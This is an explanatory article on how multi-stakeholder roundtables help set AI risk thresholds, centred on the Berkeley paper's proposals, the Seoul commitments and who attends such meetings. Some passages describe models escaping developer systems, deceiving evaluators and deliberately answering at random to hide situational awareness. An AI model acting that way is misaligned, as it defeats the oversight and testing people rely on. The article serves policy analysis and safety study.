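# Multi-stakeholder roundtables and the setting of AI risk thresholds

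## What is an AI risk threshold, and why consult a roundtable about it?

An AI risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much danger a developer or government will accept from an AI system before requiring further safeguards, a pause or a ban. Most thresholds apply to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and cover severe harms such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on infrastructure or the loss of human control. Developers write thresholds into safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangers they track and what they will do when a model reaches a limit. Lawmakers have begun to write thresholds into statutes.

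A multi-stakeholder roundtable is an invited discussion among people from several sectors, usually universities, companies, civil society groups and governments. It advises but does not make rules. Its convener calls the meeting, chooses the participants and usually writes the report. Several conveners have put AI thresholds on the agenda, at Berkeley in November 2024, at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025. They did so partly because of promises that companies and governments made in Seoul, and partly because setting a threshold involves a question that no laboratory can answer.

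### One hazard, four kinds of limit

Safety engineers use the word "risk" more narrowly than most people do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A one-in-a-million catastrophe may therefore be a larger risk than a near-certain nuisance. Other industries have long set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

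Limits for frontier AI are less settled. People in the field use at least four kinds, which are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same hazard. The table uses the example of a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Its wording is illustrative, except for the compute figure, which comes from the EU AI Act.

| Kind of limit | The hazard, stated that way | What one must know to apply it |
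|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Releasing the model must not raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in a million | The probability and the severity of the harm |
| Capability threshold | If the model can give a novice clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen, the developer must add specified safeguards before release | What the model can do |
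| Compute threshold | If training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, biological ones included | The amount of computation |
| Red line | Nobody may build a model that designs biological weapons, whatever the safeguards | Whether the model falls under the ban |

Only the risk threshold limits the harm itself, which is why Koessler and colleagues regard it as the ideal. It is also the hardest to apply, and lawmakers have sometimes defined only part of one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's Senate Bill 53 as concerning risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This sets a level of severity but uses the word "plausibly" in place of a probability.

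Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities more easily than they can forecast an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes capability thresholds as a compromise between risk and compute thresholds and gives the pathogen instructions as its example. It also mentions a newer variant, the outcome-based threshold. To apply one, a developer names the disaster to avoid and tests whether its model could uniquely enable a route to that disaster.

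A compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, is the least direct measure of the hazard. It relies on more computation tending to produce a more capable model, and on a more capable model possibly being more useful to someone planning a poisoning. Neither link always holds, so a small model with a dangerous skill can fall below the threshold while large, harmless models take up evaluators' time. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

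Red lines come from a different tradition, which Jackson and colleagues trace to the conventions against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, under which states ban something outright instead of managing its dangers. But the term is used loosely, and Jackson and colleagues elsewhere describe "red lines" that rest on measurable risk thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of the Berkeley roundtable, distinguishes the two. It argues that if the red line is a model copying itself, the threshold should be set several levels earlier, so that there is still room to act. The term "risk thresholds" can also mislead, since OpenAI used it in 2023 for limits that it had defined by capability.

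### What a model can do, what harm follows, and how much is too much

A company might decide that its model must not be substantially more useful than the internet to someone planning a biological attack, a limit much like one that Raman and colleagues recommend. This limit raises three questions that call for different kinds of answer.

Evaluators can measure what the model can do, for example with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a relevant task with the model and others use only the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Common problems include having too few participants and testing a version of the model whose refusals a determined user could get around, but better experiments can fix most of these. Defining "substantially" is harder. Raman and colleagues define it only as greater than detectable,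 and Jackson and colleagues object that "meaningful uplift", the usual phrase in this area, has no numerical definition and so cannot support consistent enforcement. The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. If each developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest models, every release may add little while the total danger rises. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

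The harm that follows from a capability has to be estimated. Jackson and colleagues insist that a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk in itself, since harm also depends on who wants to cause it, what materials they can get and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Raman and colleagues give the example of a novice who learns from a model how a weapon works but cannot obtain the material. That knowledge might be tolerable if the chance of success really is near zero. Such estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement because there have been few incidents to count. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. This is a reason to bring companies and governments together, apart from any question of values.

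Deciding how much harm is too much is a value judgement, so people can disagree about it even when they agree on the facts. Suppose two advisers agree that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by one in 100,000, or an expected 0.01 deaths a year. They also agree that the model would save ten lives a year by speeding up vaccine research, and that the estimate of the danger could be too low by a factor of a thousand, in which case expected deaths would equal lives saved. One adviser counts expected lives and recommends release. The other objects that the victims never consented, that an attack killing 1,000 people damages a society more than 1,000 scattered deaths, and that with so much doubt she would rather forgo a benefit than risk a disaster. More experiments would not resolve this disagreement, because the advisers already agree on the facts.

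Real regulators differ in this way. A survey by Ehrhart and colleagues (2020), which Koessler and colleagues draw on, found that the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and jurisdictions, a factor of 100,000. British regulators of the transport of dangerous substances are at the lenient end, and the Swiss environment office, with its limits for fixed installations and tunnels, is at the strict end. Some of the gap surely exists because some activities are more useful than others. But how much extra danger a useful activity may impose is itself part of the value judgement, so the choice is still not an engineering problem.

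A cost-benefit analysis can help set a threshold, but choosing its inputs still takes judgement. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should offset one death by looking at aviation, and they measured aviation's benefit by company revenue. Choosing revenue was itself a judgement, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that it would suit AI, since fundamental scientific advances may never show up in revenue. Copying an older industry's limit also means adopting a judgement that other people made about other benefits. The choice of what to count matters too. Raman and colleagues observe that tolerance for risk may shift a good deal if one counts quality of life as well as deaths, and that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

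Experts are still needed, because a person who has the facts wrong will apply even sound values badly. But expertise doesn't give a biologist or a machine-learning engineer any special authority over how much danger other people must bear. Developers now exercise that authority by default each time they release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% for public consultation because the assessors found no evidence that it had asked the public what level of risk they would accept. Even the Frontier Model Forum holds that risk thresholds involve "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" and should follow a discussion among stakeholders. Koessler and colleagues go further and name regulators as the most legitimate actors to define the thresholds. If they are right, a roundtable can help prepare the decision, but regulators should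 make it.

### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

Demand for such discussions grew after the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, among them Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could choose how to define the thresholds, for example by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of use, provided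 that someone could check whether a model had crossed them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A company could meet the commitments without attending a roundtable. Thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", but the only such actors the companies named were their home governments, "as appropriate". Civil society, academics and the public appear only in a later paragraph, where the companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part.

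A day later, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote that they "plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia" to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The ministers, not the companies, thus listed the members of a multi-stakeholder roundtable. The leaders' declaration of the previous day, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes governments and the same three groups working together on AI in general.

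Accounts at the time made the ministers' plan sound firmer than it was. The UK government said in a press release that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly ran the headline *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Neither phrase appears in the ministers' statement, which expressed an ambition to identify the point at which risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". The companies used the word "intolerable", which implies that somebody has judged the risk unacceptable unless adequately reduced, while "severe" describes only the size of the harm. Taken literally, this wording means that the companies took on the value judgement and the governments left it out. One would expect the reverse, since governments have the stronger claim to speak for the public, but the ministers may not have intended the difference.

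### Why a roundtable and not something else

Governments and developers could gather outside views without a roundtable. The main alternatives differ in who may take part, what they produce and whom the result binds.

| Form | Who may join | What comes out | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | People whom the convener invites, from several sectors | A report, usually by the convener | Nobody |
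| Public consultation | Anyone who wishes to respond | Responses for the authority that asked | Nobody, until the authority makes a rule |
| Expert survey | Specialists whom researchers select | A spread of individual judgements | Nobody |
| Standards committee | Delegates, often from national standards bodies | A technical standard | Those who adopt it, or whom a law or contract obliges to follow it |
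| Treaty negotiation | Governments | A treaty | The states that join it |

A survey can reach many more people than a roundtable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, collected judgements from 272 experts on the severity of different AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which respondents answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of the group. This works well for estimation but less well for the value judgement, because a respondent who finds another's limit reckless has little chance to press for the reasoning, as she could in a roundtable. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of only 22 experts and published a structured list of unsolved problems that included no limit. Such a list is a fair example of what a small meeting does well.

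A roundtable is also quick to hold. The summits in Seoul and France were nine months apart, which was far too little time for a treaty and not much for a formal standard. The drawback is that a roundtable's members do not, strictly speaking, represent anyone. A public consultation is open to people no convener would think to invite, and a treaty has the authority of the states that join it.

Many roundtables meet under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute of international affairs that devised it. Participants may use whatever they hear, but they may not reveal who said it or who attended. The convener can still publish every argument made at the meeting. The rule lets an employee of an AI company admit that her employer's biological threshold is too lax, or an official voice a doubt that her minister does not share, without being named in the press. This candour is valuable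 because companies and governments each hold facts that the other lacks. The drawback is that readers of the report cannot tell whether an argument for a looser limit came from an independent scientist or from a company that would profit from it.

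## How did the Berkeley roundtable shape a published set of thresholds?

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held two meetings on AI thresholds in late 2024 and published a paper after each. A comparison of the two papers suggests that the participants probably helped persuade the authors to cover a wider range of harms, but nobody outside the process can trace any single threshold to something a participant said.

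### Two meetings and two papers

On 12 November 2024, people from universities, companies, civil society and government met on the Berkeley campus. Later that month the centre published a first draft, *Toward Thresholds for Intolerable Risks Posed by Frontier AI Models*, and asked for comments. A stored copy of the draft is dated 15 November, three days after the meeting. On 16 December the centre held a virtual workshop about the draft, and it also received comments by email. The final version, by Raman and colleagues, came out in February 2025. They had finished most of the text by 20 January, so they seem to have done most of the revising in the five weeks or so after the workshop.

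By the authors' account, the draft dealt with malicious use and left out harms that a model might cause through its own limitations or through ordinary use. The final paper has eight categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity, meaning illegal or abusive content; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. It also adds advice on assessing a model's effects on society, and three case studies on weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation.

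Raman and colleagues widened the scope because they had come to think that the most likely harms would build up slowly. For example, banks might score loan applications with a model that marks down members of one ethnic group. Each refusal would harm one applicant, but ten years of refusals across a country could leave the whole group poorer without any single event that looked like a catastrophe. They also worried that focusing narrowly on advanced and sometimes futuristic misuse would let the industry avoid responsibility for such harm.

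The wider scope has a drawback, though, because a threshold works best where there is a fairly definite point at which to stop. Evaluators can find out before release whether a model improves an attack plan, but not whether it will deepen inequality over ten years, since that depends on who adopts it and what governments do. One could therefore accept all of the paper's claims about slow harms and still doubt that a threshold is the right tool for them.

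### Why the authors favour deliberation

Raman and colleagues recommend that several groups deliberate together on thresholds, mainly because people in different positions see different risks in the same behaviour. Their example is a model's tendency to state falsehoods. The developer may see this as an obstacle to selling the model. A firm that builds a product on the model may worry more that the developer won't disclose the training data, which makes the fault harder to correct. Users may come to rely on wrong answers, and news organisations may fear that the public will lose trust in information generally. A developer that set the threshold alone would probably think mostly about sales.

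They also want knowledge that AI specialists lack, for example of national security, environmental science and human rights. For harms that affect a whole society, they propose that researchers and civil society assess the severity, regulators set the acceptable level, and developers show that their models stay below it. The burden of proof would lie with developers, who would present a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence.

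Four months later, in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, the same five authors put more weight on conflicts of interest. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond. They pointed out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They also doubted the independence of joint industry initiatives, which get nearly all their funding from the leading developers.

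These arguments partly conflict. Company staff should take part if the aim is to pool knowledge, but if the aim is independence, they should perhaps give evidence and then leave before anyone settles on a limit. A roundtable is much better for pooling knowledge than for ensuring independence.

Raman and colleagues consulted people and then wrote down the thresholds that they themselves thought right, so deliberation did not, strictly speaking, set the Berkeley thresholds. They report no vote or consensus among the participants, who do not necessarily endorse the result. Raman and colleagues are open about this, and offer the paper as a starting point for other people's deliberations.

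### "Good, not perfect" thresholds

Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds because reliable estimates of the worst harms may never be available. They cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once in every 560 to 13,000 years. The top of that range is about 23 times the bottom, and critics disputed the assumptions behind it. A government that waited for better figures on AI-assisted attacks might get them only from an attack. Raman and colleagues would rather set cautious limits now and revise them as the evidence improves.

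In practice, this means setting a threshold where a model makes a "substantial" difference to an attacker rather than a "severe" one. Some thresholds should also ignore a model's safeguards, since users can often get around a model's refusals with prompts or remove them with further training. The paper is most cautious about open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. It suggests a limit for these models about halfway to the ability of a human expert.

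However, they want small increases in danger to prompt closer study rather than count as intolerable. If the limit were set at any detectable increase, a developer would have a reason to run small, insensitive tests that detected nothing.

This is a sensible approach to uncertainty, but it leaves the role of benefits unclear. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and say that no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. They also want regulators to weigh risks against benefits when a model is approaching the intolerable level. Since they deliberately place the threshold below the point of severe harm, a model between "substantial" and "severe" seems to fall under both rules. It could be forbidden, or its value to medicine could count in its favour. They reduce the problem by saying that some thresholds should trigger stricter risk management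 instead of a halt, but they don't say which ones.

### How far could anyone test the thresholds?

The paper proposes at least one threshold for each of its eight categories. The table paraphrases some of them. The last column is an assessment of how far evaluators could apply each one and does not come from the paper.

| Category | Proposed threshold | Could evaluators test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature or technical manuals | Fairly well, with an uplift study; the case study supplies numbers |
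| Cyberattacks | The model can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt | Partly; experts can try the model on attack tasks, but the defenders' pace shows only after release |
| Model autonomy | The model can copy itself or escape from its developer's systems | Fairly well, in a sealed environment, though a failed attempt does not prove inability |
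| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety | Poorly, because a successful deceiver would pass the test |
| Toxicity | The model complies with requests for illegal toxic content | Well, but the authors give no permitted failure rate, so one lapse might count |
| Discrimination | Measured bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes | Partly; auditors can compare outcomes between groups, but the authors do not name the standards |
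| Socioeconomic disruption | The model can displace many jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live | Hardly at all before release |

The threshold for socioeconomic disruption is the oddest of these, because it depends as much on a country's welfare state as on the model. The same system could be intolerable in one country and acceptable in its neighbour, and could become intolerable after an election changed welfare policy. A developer in California could not apply such a threshold to a product it sells in 100 countries, though it may well be the right way to think about unemployment.

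Raman and colleagues accept that most of the thresholds need more work. In two examples of how to make them precise, they leave the key numbers as letters, such as an "x%" increase in the reach of misinformation. They describe their work as a template for policymakers and developers to complete, and they fill in what they can in the case studies.

**Weapons.** This case study does give numbers. The paper's general guidance leaves "substantial" vague, but here the authors would treat a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it did one of the following:

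- raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, assuming that the attacker makes the attempt;
- raised the accuracy, completeness or similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
- closed half the gap between non-experts and experts, provided that this came to at least 10 points.

Developers already run tests that could supply such figures. Before Meta released its Llama 3 models, teams in an uplift study wrote plans for a fictitious biological or chemical attack, and experts scored the plans at four stages. The model would cross the threshold if it raised the plans' accuracy score from 40 to 66, but not if it raised the score to 64.

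These are capability thresholds, despite the word "risk" in the paper's title. They leave out how often people attempt such attacks and how many would die. If someone makes one serious attempt per century, a model that raises the chance of success by 24 points, just under the limit, would add 0.24 successful attacks per century, or roughly one in 400 per year. That is about 2,400 times the previous section's illustrative risk threshold of one in a million per year for an attack killing 1,000 people. The true figure could be much smaller, because attackers must also obtain materials and avoid the police, so a better plan on paper does not make an attack equally likely to succeed in reality. Still, it is hard to call 25 points a cautious limit without an estimate of how attempts and test scores relate to actual attacks, which the case study doesn't provide.

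**Deception.** No method of detecting deception directly seemed mature enough to rely on, so Raman and colleagues looked for an ability that a deceptive model would need. They chose situational awareness, in particular the ability to tell a test from real use. A model that guessed would be right half the time. They propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it is right at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended. Developers should stop scaling up any model that poses an intolerable risk.

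This can be measured, but the result depends on the length of the test, which the authors don't specify. On 20 questions, a model that guesses will score 60% or more about a quarter of the time, but on 1,000 it almost never will. More seriously, the authors point out that a model aware of the test could deliberately answer at random and stay at 50% however capable it became. They therefore have less confidence in the 60% figure than in their general threshold against deceiving evaluators, and advise regulators to rely mainly on the general threshold, although nobody yet knows how to measure it.

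The paper proposes no general numerical threshold for misinformation, and its reason is convincing. An error rate that does little harm in a novel may do a great deal in a courtroom. The paper suggests scoring how uncertain a model is about each answer and checking the scores against the facts. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers, about 90% of them should be correct. Regulators in each field could combine these scores with estimates of how far errors would spread and how much damage they would do, and keep a model out of sensitive work if both its uncertainty and the estimated risk were high.

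Under the threshold, misinformation is intolerable when it causes immediate, severe harm that its rapid spread could worsen, such as false information about vaccines during a pandemic. Evaluators would often learn that a model had crossed this threshold only after the harm had begun, which fits badly with the paper's aim of preventing harm in advance. The paper also asks whether it's already too late to set a limit on misinformation, and suggests that social media has made people more tolerant of it. A threshold that follows public tolerance may keep rising as people get used to the harm.

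### How much credit do the participants deserve?

Raman and colleagues write that feedback from the December workshop "greatly influenced" their revision. They were in a position to know, and the scope did widen after the workshop, but the remark doesn't identify any specific change that the feedback prompted. The final paper includes no minutes of either meeting and no comments from participants. It also doesn't list which suggestions the authors accepted or rejected, so readers cannot tell how many participants, if any, asked for a category on discrimination.

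One other possible cause is the second draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a document meant to help developers comply with the EU AI Act. It came out on 19 December, three days after the workshop. Raman and colleagues say that policy developments such as this draft had made the importance of slow, cumulative harms evident, and that their workshops "echoed" the point. Taken literally, this means the participants confirmed something the authors had also learned elsewhere. The workshop may have had more influence on other changes, such as the decision to add case studies, but the authors don't say so.

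The argument for a wider scope was also in print before either meeting. The works the authors cite for it include a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on risks to society as a whole, and Russell took part in at least one of the meetings. If he made the same argument there, we couldn't tell whether the authors got it from his paper or from the discussion.

The authorship also changed between the draft and the final paper. Anthony Barrett was the draft's first-named author, but the final paper lists him as a participant instead, and Krystal Jackson became an author. A new author can change a paper's scope even without a workshop.

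At least one of the numbers has a documented source, an earlier evaluation report by an AI developer. Raman and colleagues explain that their 25-point limit for weapons roughly matches the "yellow line" that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used when it tested Claude 3 Opus. They interpreted the number more strictly than Anthropic, which reserved the phrase "substantial lowering of barriers" for its higher "red line", where a non-expert reaches the level of an expert. Raman and colleagues thought that this accepted too much risk. Roundtable participants may have encouraged them to be stricter.

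The November roundtable's influence is even harder to establish than the workshop's. The draft that followed was the first, so there is no earlier text to compare it with. If the date on the stored copy is right, the authors must have written much of it before the meeting. The draft's narrow scope could mean that nobody at the roundtable asked for a wider one, or that somebody did but three days was too little time to act on it. The authors say that their "workshops", in the plural, supported the wider scope, which slightly favours the second explanation.

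It is reasonable to credit the consultation with helping to widen the scope, because the authors say it did and the sequence of events is consistent with that. Crediting it with particular thresholds would require better evidence. The centre could have supplied much of that evidence by publishing the comments anonymously alongside the authors' replies.

### What has happened to the paper since

The documented users of the paper are researchers, several of them connected to the Berkeley centre. Ziosi and colleagues, whose 2026 review has one author affiliated with the centre, cite it for its thresholds on toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. They also note that others doubt whether such harms can be expressed in risk management terms at all, a difficulty much like the one shown in the table above.

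The centre has continued the work itself by organising a public discussion of companies' thresholds and governments' red lines, which Bay Area Science advertised in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. It also published a more technical study, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by a team that overlaps with the earlier one. The new study uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, to study AI-assisted phishing. The aim is to estimate the likelihood of harm from what a model can do, which the 2025 paper's cyber thresholds provided no way to do.

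Three of the final paper's five authors also worked on the later study by Jackson and colleagues, which examined how to quantify risk and returned to a scope close to that of the November draft. It covers only catastrophic misuse and parts of the loss-of-control problem. It explicitly excludes worker displacement and algorithmic bias, the harms that the Berkeley authors had given as their reason for widening the scope. Jackson and colleagues do not say that those harms matter less, and they think some of their questions about method may apply to them too.

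No developer or government appears to have adopted any of the Berkeley thresholds so far, though a company could have borrowed from the paper without saying so.

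## Who takes part, and who is missing?

The arguments made at a roundtable depend on whom the convener invites, including the balance between company employees and human rights lawyers. Anyone weighing the roundtable's advice therefore needs to know who attended and whom they worked for. Of the three main meetings on AI thresholds, only the Paris session has a public record of every speaker's employer.

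### Three guest lists

| | Berkeley | Paris | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and where | On campus in November 2024 and online in December | Near Paris, 7 February 2025 | London, 4 December 2025 |
| Who took part | 32 named people "and others" across the two meetings | Nine panellists and three other speakers | 76 experts from 16 countries in the closed session on red lines |
| Employers | Not published | Published for every speaker | Not published for the closed session |
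| Can one count the sectors? | No | Yes, for the speakers but not the audience | No |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran the Paris session with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An Oxford academic moderated both panels. The OECD's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists nine panellists. Three came from industry (Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum) and three from public bodies (the EU AI Office, the UK institute and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency). Two more came from SaferAI and Humane Intelligence, outside groups that scrutinise AI companies and systems, and one came from a university.

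In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the organisers wrote that "representatives from the nuclear and aviation industries" had taken part. According to the programme, these were a nuclear safety official and a professor of aerospace engineering. Both could explain how their fields set limits, but neither represented a company that has to pay to meet those limits.

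Raman and colleagues name the 32 Berkeley participants but not their employers. Two of them also spoke in Paris, where the programme lists Chris Meserole as the head of the Frontier Model Forum and Maeve Ryan as an AI policy manager at Meta. Readers could look up the other 30, but people change jobs, so the results would be guesses rather than a documented count. When some of the same people attend two roundtables, similar conclusions from both are weaker confirmation than they seem.

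The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, runs the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) gives the total of 76 participants and says that they included staff of frontier AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO, but not how many came from each. The figure of 16 countries could mean nearly five people from each, or 61 from Britain and one from each of the others. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) names 14 speakers from the whole day, only one of whom, from Anthropic, worked for a developer. But that list is incomplete and doesn't show who attended the closed session.

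### What each group knows, and what it wants

Developers know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how an unreleased model performed in internal tests, how often customers try to misuse the current one, and what a safeguard costs to run. A strict threshold could delay a product worth billions, but developers may still have reasons to want one. A company that has already paid for elaborate safeguards may gain from a rule that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet, and all developers would suffer if one competitor's model contributed to a disaster. Their interests also differ with their products. The Berkeley paper's suggested lower limit for open-weight models would cost a company that gives its models away far more than one that sells access online. No developer can supply an impartial view of how much danger the public should bear from its products.

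Companies also have an interest in the consultation itself. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, asks policymakers to define "high-risk" AI through "a collaborative, robust stakeholder process". Its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* also favour voluntary and flexible standards. There are good arguments for consulting the people who must follow a rule, but a company that expects regulation would want to be consulted regardless.

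Only governments can make a threshold legally binding, and they also hold intelligence on would-be attackers. Their AI safety institutes can test models without relying on a developer's own report, though institutes that depend on developers for early access to models have a reason to stay on good terms with them. A minister may fear being blamed for a disaster that a stricter limit would have prevented, but she also wants investment and perhaps a military advantage. The Future Society reports that participants in Athens expected governments to claim national security exemptions and accept superficial human oversight for fear of losing an AI race. They also thought some governments would hesitate to restrict AI in their own power grids and water systems if this slowed the economy. A government can speak only for its own citizens, though the same model will also affect people elsewhere.

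Academics know how to design tests and estimate rare events, and a professor can usually criticise a company without losing her job. But academics also have their own interests. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of a disputed medical guideline, argues that researchers on guideline panels may be protecting their careers, their future funding or a theory they have spent their working lives on. Similarly, an AI researcher who specialises in uplift studies would benefit from a threshold that made them compulsory. Academics also cannot supply a company's internal data unless the company shares it, and they have no mandate from the public.

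Civil society groups are more likely to know how harm reaches people, such as what happens to a family after an automated system wrongly refuses its benefits claim. These groups often campaign for strict thresholds. Winning one may bring them donors, while their supporters may see a sensible compromise as a defeat. Few of them can check a developer's test results, and nobody elected them. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) credits civil society with exposing harms where governments are weak, but warns that these groups cannot substitute for state accountability.

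Specialists from nuclear power and aviation have worked with numerical limits. They know how engineers show that they have met a limit and what regulators do when the evidence changes. They have little to gain or lose from an AI threshold, which makes them useful critics of the other participants, though they naturally prefer their own profession's methods. But they cannot supply the accident statistics that AI lacks, and experience of certifying an aircraft for one purpose may not help much with a model that has thousands of uses.

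### Who is usually absent

Nobody on the Paris programme spoke for a community that AI had harmed or might harm. The Athens speakers did include such an advocate, the head of 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. Raman and colleagues recommend engaging with vulnerable populations and their advocates, but without affiliations, readers cannot tell how far they did so themselves.

Affected people could correct mistakes that experts are likely to make about how severe a harm is. Suppose a lending model refuses 12% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% of similar applicants from another. An auditor might call the gap small, but members of a group that banks turned away for generations might see it as the continuation of an old injustice. Raman and colleagues similarly write that unequal performance can cause deep resentment and loss of trust, depending on how a society has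 treated the people concerned.

The general public rarely attends either, although the participants in Paris agreed that it should have a continuing role in setting thresholds. Conveners can also reach the public through consultations. Thousands of citizens and experts contributed to one for the AI Action Summit, according to a post on the OECD's AI policy site. A consultation reaches far more people than a roundtable, but it doesn't let citizens question developers.

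Leaving out poorer countries matters because, as the Berkeley authors point out, a rich country can absorb damage that a poorer one cannot. The $1 billion in California's Senate Bill 53 is one part in 20,000 of annual output in a country that produces $20 trillion a year. In a country that produces $10 billion, it is a tenth, and there may be no spare power station to switch on while engineers repair a damaged one. A panel from rich countries could therefore choose $1 billion in good faith as the threshold for severe damage, and so class a national disaster in a poorer country as minor. Raman and colleagues compare this to climate change, which harms low-income countries that contributed little to it.

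Delegates from poorer countries would not necessarily ask for stricter limits. In a district with one doctor for 50,000 people, a medical model that sometimes makes mistakes might still save many lives, and a threshold written in California could keep it out. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* describes governments in the Global South as short of resources, dependent on foreign suppliers and under pressure to adopt AI quickly. Their priorities could lead them to favor either stricter or looser limits, so a convener has to ask them.

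*Global AI Governance* (2025) is more pessimistic and claims that southern countries "cannot meaningfully participate" because they lack computing power. This seems too strong, because a lack of computing power limits their part in judging a model's capabilities much more than their part in judging how severe the harm would be. A Zambian engineer needs no data centre to explain how long her city's hospitals could run without the electricity grid, but she would need one, or a partner she trusted, to check what a developer says about its model's abilities.

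Chinese developers are harder to assess. None appeared on the Paris panels, where every panellist's organisation was based in Europe or North America. The Berkeley and Athens records don't name enough employers to show whether any attended. At least one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had made a promise about thresholds by signing the Seoul commitments, but other companies were discussing thresholds without it. Chinese academics have taken part elsewhere. The AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable* describes a 2025 meeting in Geneva on catastrophic risks that an institute at Tsinghua University helped to organise.

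If Chinese developers stay away, they may reject a threshold as a rule their rivals wrote, and American companies may reject it because it leaves their Chinese competitors free to continue. The participants in Athens thought that the United States and China would have to coordinate before any universal red line on loss of control could work. Inviting Chinese civil society would only partly fill the gap. According to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), state-sanctioned organisations in China play a larger role than independent ones, so the groups invited might only repeat the government's view.

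### Do conflicts of interest change recommendations?

Nobody appears to have measured how company ties affect AI roundtables, but researchers have studied a similar problem in medicine for years. Panels of doctors write guidelines on which drugs to prescribe, and many of these doctors receive money from the companies that sell the drugs. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that compared recommendations by authors with and without such ties.

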